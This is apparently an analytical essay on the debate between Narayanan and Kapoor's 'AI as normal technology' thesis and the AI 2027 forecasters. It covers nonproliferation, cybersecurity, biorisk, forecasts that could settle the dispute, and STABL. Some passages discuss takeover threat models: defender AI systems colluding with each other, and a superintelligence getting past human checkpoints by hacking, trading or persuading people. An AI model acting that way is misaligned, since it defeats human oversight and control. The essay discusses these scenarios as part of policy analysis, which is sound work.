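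Containing a superintelligence would require governments to concentrate power over AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people would do with that power than about the superintelligence itself. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever stronger measures, from licences for each model to limits on where researchers may travel. They cite the designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" as an early warning. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though governments could control enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI.

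AI Snake Oil also cites earlier attempts to restrict digital technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have criminalised putting bomb-making instructions on the internet. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

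These are good examples of government overreach, but neither technology could have killed millions of people. The authors do not oppose every restriction. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The danger of central control is also no longer hypothetical. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials in 2026 considering restrictions on open models and limiting the most advanced models to trusted partners, while control over AI policy moves towards intelligence agencies.

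In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. He asks whether a state could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He says hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. A treaty that slowed the leading companies in both the United States and China would reduce their power as well as the risk of losing control. This is a strong answer to the charge that nonproliferation helps incumbents, though it does not address the power that enforcing the treaty would give governments.

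Power could also become more concentrated without new restrictions. In his review for Jotwell, Paul Ohm, who is sympathetic to the authors, thinks they rely too much on resilience and say too little about a few technology companies that are already too powerful. In *AI Security Policy*, ekr (2026) notes that customers who use a model on a company's servers have to trust that company with their data, while a downloaded model may have come from someone who trained it to misbehave. ekr therefore wants trusted developers to offer both hosted and downloadable models.

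### Attack and defence in computer security

AI Snake Oil's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. In a passage quoted by Understanding AI, the book notes that hackers have long had software that finds bugs much faster than a person can. Defenders have the same tools, and a multibillion-dollar security industry, rather than criminals, does most of the development. The book concludes that the tools have improved security on balance.

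One such tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until it fails. Google has added language models to its fuzzers to find more flaws in open-source software. A defender can often test a program before releasing it and see parts of it that an outsider can't. Once the defender fixes a bug, attackers can't use it against the new version.

But a repair helps only the people who install it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet gave attackers a large advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. How long an organisation is in danger depends on two delays:

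time exposed = time the defender needs − head start over attackers

Suppose attackers get a new ability six months after the leading companies, and defenders can start work at once. A software company that needs one month to prepare is safe. A hospital that needs 18 months is exposed for a year. Restrictions that held attackers back for another three months would cut the hospital's exposure to nine months, while money and staff that let it finish in six months would cut the exposure to zero. The example supports the authors' preference for helping the hospital, but also shows that restrictions are useful when nobody provides that help. The authors admit that American governments have been bad at providing it, since it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

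The most important test so far came on 5 December 2026. In "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They informed the US government before the public, and they are keeping the names of the algorithms and their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is genuine and affects algorithms now in use, according to The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat" (December 2026).

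Organisations can defend themselves as the authors would recommend, by replacing the old algorithms with newer ones called post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected. Making models refuse to do mathematics would not have helped. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may soon find them too. This supports the authors' view that secrecy provides only a short delay.

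Defenders got that time because the companies had not released the models and chose not to publish the details of the weaknesses, which is less favourable to the case against restricting AI. If anyone had been able to download the models from the start, attackers could have begun looking on the same day as defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI do not plan to finish changing over until the first half of 2027, and a school or small hospital will probably take longer. If the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, the change will not protect messages that a spy has already copied.

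The announcement also counts against a prediction in the 2024 essay. AI Snake Oil argued that outsiders should lead the testing because developers would rather not find out how much their models could help attackers. If they found out, they would have to admit it without being able to prevent it. In this case the developers found out and admitted it, although outsiders still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

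### Biological weapons

The book also recommends guarding the physical steps in biology, through laboratory security and controls on components. It argues that these measures are needed even without AI, since COVID may have come from a laboratory leak. The 2026 essay also proposes better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tests in which trusted experts try to get past the safeguards. These measures are restrictions too, but they apply to materials that few people need, whereas restrictions on AI affect almost everyone.

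AI Snake Oil argues that information is the easy part of making a biological weapon. An attacker also has to obtain the materials, grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the pathogen. A chatbot that lists the steps may therefore be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested this in "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and had them attempt harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, but this difference fell just short of the usual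 standard for statistical significance.

The result supports the authors' claim that practical skill is a serious obstacle, but it can't rule out that AI provides a dangerous amount of help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 22 per cent. The models date from mid-2025, and the trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and might gain more from expert advice.

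Anthropic has been more cautious. It introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), it treated that model as reaching the lower of two thresholds for such weapons, which concerns known ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), it then judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Anthropic's caution does not contradict the trial, because a company may treat a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out. But it does mean that a leading developer no longer relies solely on the difficulty of laboratory work. Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

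Kapoor and Narayanan write that terrorists' possible use of AI no more makes bioterrorism an AI risk than their use of the internet makes it an internet risk. This is a useful reminder that the same defenses work whether terrorists use AI or the internet, but it leaves open how strong those defenses have to be. If AI tripled the number of people able to attempt an attack, a screening system would have to cut the share of them it misses by two-thirds to keep the danger the same.

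Recovery is also much harder from a pandemic than from a computer attack. A software company can send out a repair within days, but COVID vaccines took most of a year to develop even though scientists worked unusually fast. Suppose that ten people catch a new virus and the number of infections doubles every five days. After 90 days it would have doubled 18 times:

10 × 2¹⁸ ≈ 2.6 million infections

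If it doubled every ten days instead, there would be about 5,100. Anything that slows the spread from the first day is therefore very valuable, and some of these measures need no warning. A reader of the 2024 essay suggested better ventilation in buildings, which is worth having anyway because of existing viruses. Resilience against a pandemic has to consist mostly of preparing in advance, because society may not get a chance to learn from a first attack. For the same reason, restricting the most dangerous biological knowledge in models is worth more than restricting their ability to find software bugs.

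### Preparing decades ahead

Ohm takes from the authors' work the view that laws against the dangers of superintelligence would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. Alexander accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early action is less likely to succeed, but he thinks this only reduces the benefit of acting early and doesn't eliminate it. He argues that even if powerful AI is many decades away, it will be a problem for today's children. He adds that AI would not have to be superintelligent to be a grave challenge, because systems only as capable as the most brilliant people could pose one if they worked much faster and companies could make as many copies as they liked.

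The cryptography announcement is the best example for his argument. Mathematicians had known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption. The American standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, although nobody had built such a computer. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in current cryptography two years later, work on the distant and uncertain quantum threat had already produced replacements that the companies say are unaffected by this different threat.

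Cryptographers knew exactly what a quantum computer could break, but AI safety researchers lack comparable knowledge about future AI. The safest investments against future AI are therefore those that do not depend on a particular forecast, which include most of AI Snake Oil's proposals.

| Measure | If the main danger is people misusing AI | If the main danger is AI out of human control |
|---|---|---|
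| Laboratory security and screening of orders | Makes it harder to obtain a virus | Also hinders a system working through hired people |
| Repairing software in hospitals and power grids | Closes ways in | Closes the same ways in |
| Early warning and reports of incidents | Shows which attacks have become possible | Shows new kinds of misbehaviour |
| Ventilation and stocks of protective equipment | Slows an engineered pandemic | Slows one that an AI system caused |
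| Open release of the most capable models | Helps defenders and attackers | Leaves nobody able to switch off every copy |
| Licences and limits on computing power | Delay attackers but concentrate power | May give researchers time to find a remedy |

The first four measures are useful under both views, though they would give less protection against a system clever enough to get round them all. Alexander also warns that AI-based defences are worthless if the defenders' systems are misaligned too. In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, American and Chinese systems meant to guard against each other make a deal instead. Ventilation and locked freezers avoid this problem because they do not rely on AI.

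The camps disagree about the last two measures, and the authors' advice on them is hard to carry out. They want governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the authors expect, but a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It can relax a licensing rule that turns out to be unnecessary, although the authors have good reason to fear that it won't.

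## What the two sides agree on and what would show either wrong

People can agree on laboratory security and incident reporting without agreeing about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor explored how far such agreement goes in 2025. Between them, they debated Daniel Kokotajlo, his AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland, and Ajeya Cotra, and they signed a joint statement with three of AI 2027's authors. The two sides expected much the same from the next few years, so it is hard to tell early on who is right.

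### A "very weak claim"

In their September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim" and accept that many readers find it almost tautological. They summarize it as the idea that the long path from capability to impact gives people many chances to intervene. They write that anyone who accepts this causal picture accepts the thesis. They think it still needs stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it, and two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

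The AI 2027 team has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. The two decline because they think human choices could still lead to very different futures. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

The obvious objection is that the thesis can't be tested if it is compatible with any advance in capability. Defending it as a weak claim doesn't answer this, because a near-tautology can't support such a strong conclusion about how easily people can control AI.

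The objection succeeds against the causal picture alone, but the authors also make claims that could turn out to be false. They expect AI's effects to take decades, and they made two explicit predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

A breakthrough can also count against a view that allows for it, if the rival view made the breakthrough more likely. The effect on a reader's beliefs is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the news if Narayanan and Kapoor are right / chance of the news if AI 2027's authors are right)

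Suppose a reader thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are as likely to be right as their opponents. Suppose also that the chance of a major breakthrough within a year is 50 per cent if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and 90 per cent if their opponents are. If the breakthrough happens, the reader's confidence in Narayanan and Kapoor should fall from 50 to about 36 per cent. If it doesn't, that confidence should rise to about 83 per cent. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to say that a breakthrough should make nobody more sceptical of them, unless they expect breakthroughs as confidently as their opponents do.

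Narayanan gave a better defence in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his April 2025 debate with Cotra. He accepted that his claim about the outside world limiting AI's progress is too imprecise for a yes-or-no forecasting question. He proposed that each side list what it expects to see, and that people then judge which list fits the evidence better. This is reasonable, but both sides would have to fix their lists in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in the guide that each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as evidence about the speed of adoption comes in. They also write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, so waiting for small signs of error could be dangerous.

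### Whether "normal" is the right word

The authors say in the guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They added "normal" to contrast their view with the idea that AI is an exception to history.

They still expect a strange future. When Cotra asked whether chief executives would end up leaving every decision to AI, Narayanan answered that "we're definitely headed for that world", though he expected it to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared running a company without AI to running one today without the internet.

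The comparison with the internet is weak because the internet gives executives information but leaves the decisions to them. The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent for the scale of the change, but when machines took over most physical work, people moved to mental work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI eventually to take over most mental tasks too, leaving people to control AI systems and decide how to use them. They may be right, but no earlier technology shows that this work would occupy most people.

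Other critics object to the word "normal" because AI behaves so oddly. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, sympathises with the thesis but worries that the word suggests a technology people already understand. The computer scientist Ben Recht is blunter: "I don't think AI is snake oil OR normal technology." The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Recht in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* and proposes comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies. They too are vast information-processing systems that nobody fully understands or controls, and they have been changing society for two centuries. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi returned to the idea in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* in 2026.

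Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, defends the word "normal" by arguing that new technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs, and go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up. On this reading, calling AI normal means that it fits a familiar pattern and doesn't imply that it will cause little disruption. The word is still a poor guide to how much change Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

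### The joint statement of November 2025

Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* on 12 November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Alexander, the fiercest critic of the original essay among AI 2027's authors, did not take part. The project began at a workshop in July, where Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

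The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and does almost everything they can do faster and more cheaply. All five agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, although the AI 2027 side thinks it may stop being one shortly before then. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

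This concession makes the thesis testable, with a deadline of about 2035. The one loophole is that Narayanan and Kapoor consider AGI a property of a system together with its environment, so they could deny that a brilliant system inside a laboratory counts as AGI.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this shows about real jobs |
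| Everyday errands | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | AI 2027's authors expect a solution probably within ten years, and the others much later |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control them on its own | AI 2027's authors might allow it after rigorous proof of safety |
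| Self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether a lack of real-world data would slow it down |

The five also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it lets people learn about AI's weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor separately predict that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

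All five expected that in early 2029, AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, so if mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early. This should surprise Narayanan and Kapoor more than the AI 2027 team, who had "only barely" agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

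### What the debates identified as decisive

Cotra told Narayanan that she feared AI companies would use their systems mainly to speed up AI research, so that people outside would see little change until the systems were far more capable. Narayanan called this a key disagreement. He expects gradual effects on the rest of the world whatever happens inside the companies, because he thinks AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* draws the same contrast between AI that develops in near isolation and AI that improves through constant exchange between research and use.

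According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of Kapoor and Lifland's debate on 6 May 2025, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible. They disagreed more about the human role. Kapoor expected people to keep an important job monitoring AI and checking its work, but Lifland thought that job would be brief because AI would become better at monitoring too.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had the fullest exchange in a 2025 podcast episode, Bankless' *LIMITLESS*. They began by agreeing that the economy of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. In Kokotajlo's scenario, capabilities grow inside AI companies during 2027 and begin to transform the economy in 2028.

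Kokotajlo defined superintelligence as an AI agent at least slightly better than the best people at every important mental task. Narayanan doubted that a slight advantage could transform much. A faster surgeon barely speeds up a hospital, because other steps still delay patients. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly more capable than the best human, and doubling in number every six months. At that rate they would outnumber humanity after about six and a half years. Narayanan replied that nobody has to let AI systems multiply and work unsupervised, and he thought people would choose not to.

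They then disagreed about whether that caution would last. Narayanan cited Air Canada, which had to pay after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. He expects such liability to force companies to develop good controls before they give AI serious responsibilities. Kokotajlo agreed that most companies are cautious now. But he expects AI companies with superintelligence to tell governments that China will win unless they remove the rules, and he thinks Narayanan's side would lose that political fight. He therefore wants to intervene before anyone builds superintelligence. Narayanan puts more hope in the hospitals, banks and law firms that decide how to use AI.

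Both sides made large concessions about timing. Narayanan said that if capabilities accelerated massively and research on control did not, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic with another 15 years to prepare. Much of their disagreement about the danger is therefore about timing, so evidence about the speed of AI research matters to both.

### Checkpoints and human weakness

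The dispute over when to intervene also appears in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis of three arguments common in the media. Swoboda and colleagues do not discuss Narayanan and Kapoor, but two of the arguments resemble theirs. The third, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, is not central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it.

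According to the "Argument from Human Frailty", AI threatens humanity only in combination with human carelessness, ignorance or malice, and since society has good reasons to reduce these anyway, it has little need to study AI takeovers. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly when they propose defences that are useful with or without AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study takeovers to learn which weaknesses matter most. They add that if every disaster counts as a human failure, the argument is true but uninformative. The first criticism does not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they support research on AI risks. The second applies to their claim that harm arises from deployment, if internal tests count as deployment.

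They rely more heavily on the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can do the most harm. People could refuse to build it, withhold resources and weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists, because such a system could get past them by hacking, trading or persuading people. They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it, and competitors would have to agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

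The criticism of the late checkpoints would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because it assumes a system far better than people in virtually every field, including persuasion. They deny that such a system is coherent or possible. But much depends on that denial, because if they are wrong about what AI can become, having many checkpoints gives little protection. The criticism of the early checkpoint is more of a problem for Kokotajlo, whose plan needs governments and companies to stop in time.

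Swoboda and colleagues conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to make existential risk a lower priority. They treat existential risk mainly as extinction, so they say less about a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

### Observations that would change their minds

Narayanan gave Cotra a fairly concrete list of evidence that would change his views. Kokotajlo told Narayanan what the world would look like if his own forecast were wrong, and the joint statement adds a date. The table compares these criteria with the evidence available at the end of 2026.

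| Observation | Whose view it would weaken | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that reliably does jobs such as planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | Narayanan's | Recent tests still found frequent mistakes with charges and refunds |
| Skill at a messy real-world job, learned almost entirely in a laboratory | Narayanan's | Software is the nearest case, but computers can check much of that work |
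| AI companies letting AI lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums | Narayanan's | OpenAI's agents do many research tasks but little high-level planning |
| Many products built on language models, but no automation of AI research | Kokotajlo's | Progress at Anthropic points the other way |
| Agents that still fail at simple errands in 2035 | AI 2027's authors' | Too early to tell |

Narayanan said that seeing companies defer to AI in this way would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Outsiders usually can't see whether companies do this, so he and Cotra both supported rules requiring companies to disclose how they use their own systems. METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic has since provided some of this information.

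He also named evidence that would change his mind about policy. If attackers began to benefit more than defenders as AI improved, he would consider whether to slow down at some level of capability. To measure this, he wants regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. He could also accept some form of pause if a controlled trial showed that AI could guide secondary-school students through making smallpox, provided that freely available models were not equally capable.

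AI 2027 is also hard to prove wrong quickly. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published the scenario in April 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but dates that move by two to four years in seven months are hard to test. A median also allows an even chance of a later arrival, so reaching 2031 without strong AGI would not refute Kokotajlo. Thompson reports a forecast that can be tested sooner, from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gives AI a 60 per cent chance of reaching the threshold of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

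### STABL and the authors' position in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a nonprofit research organisation they founded on four theses.

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- The speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social change more than progress in AI's capabilities will.
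- Institutions keep society stable in turbulent times, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

The founders place other views on a chart according to how seriously people take AI's potential and the bottlenecks that limit its effects.

| | Give bottlenecks little weight | Take bottlenecks seriously |
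|---|---|---|
| Take AI's potential seriously | Superintelligence will sweep every obstacle aside | STABL |
| Give AI's potential little weight | – | Existing jobs, rules and organisations should stay as they are |

They put many heads of AI companies in the top-left box with some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down. This is unfair to Kokotajlo, who told Narayanan that bottlenecks were "extremely important" but estimated that superintelligent systems could overcome them and automate the economy in about a year. He and the founders disagree about how long bottlenecks would last, a question the chart doesn't cover.

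The second thesis is the old argument about slow diffusion, but much of the argument around it has changed since *AI Snake Oil*. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI was not very high on the ladder of generality. They now expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly". They once barely discussed self-improvement, but it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. Their tone has changed too. Narayanan, who rejects the usual idea of superintelligence, ended his July 2026 keynote with a vision of people and AI forming a "co-superintelligence".

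STABL also aims to remove some of the bottlenecks it studies. For example, Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulations could replace some clinical testing if AI speeds up drug discovery but trials still take years. This is in tension with the safety argument that slow adoption gives society time to respond. They can reasonably answer that faster drug trials would not give an AI system more power over people. But they will have to judge each bottleneck separately, because some also protect people.

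The lab's plan for measuring self-improvement is the best answer so far to the charge that nobody can test the thesis. In a project called CRUX, the researchers give AI agents long, open-ended tasks, including original AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the first papers by leading agents, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers start to accept such papers, a test that Narayanan and Kapoor helped to choose will have produced evidence against their expectations. Continued rejections would be weaker evidence in their favour, because AI could greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments long before it could write a paper that experts would accept. METR thinks AI is already speeding up research this much at Anthropic.
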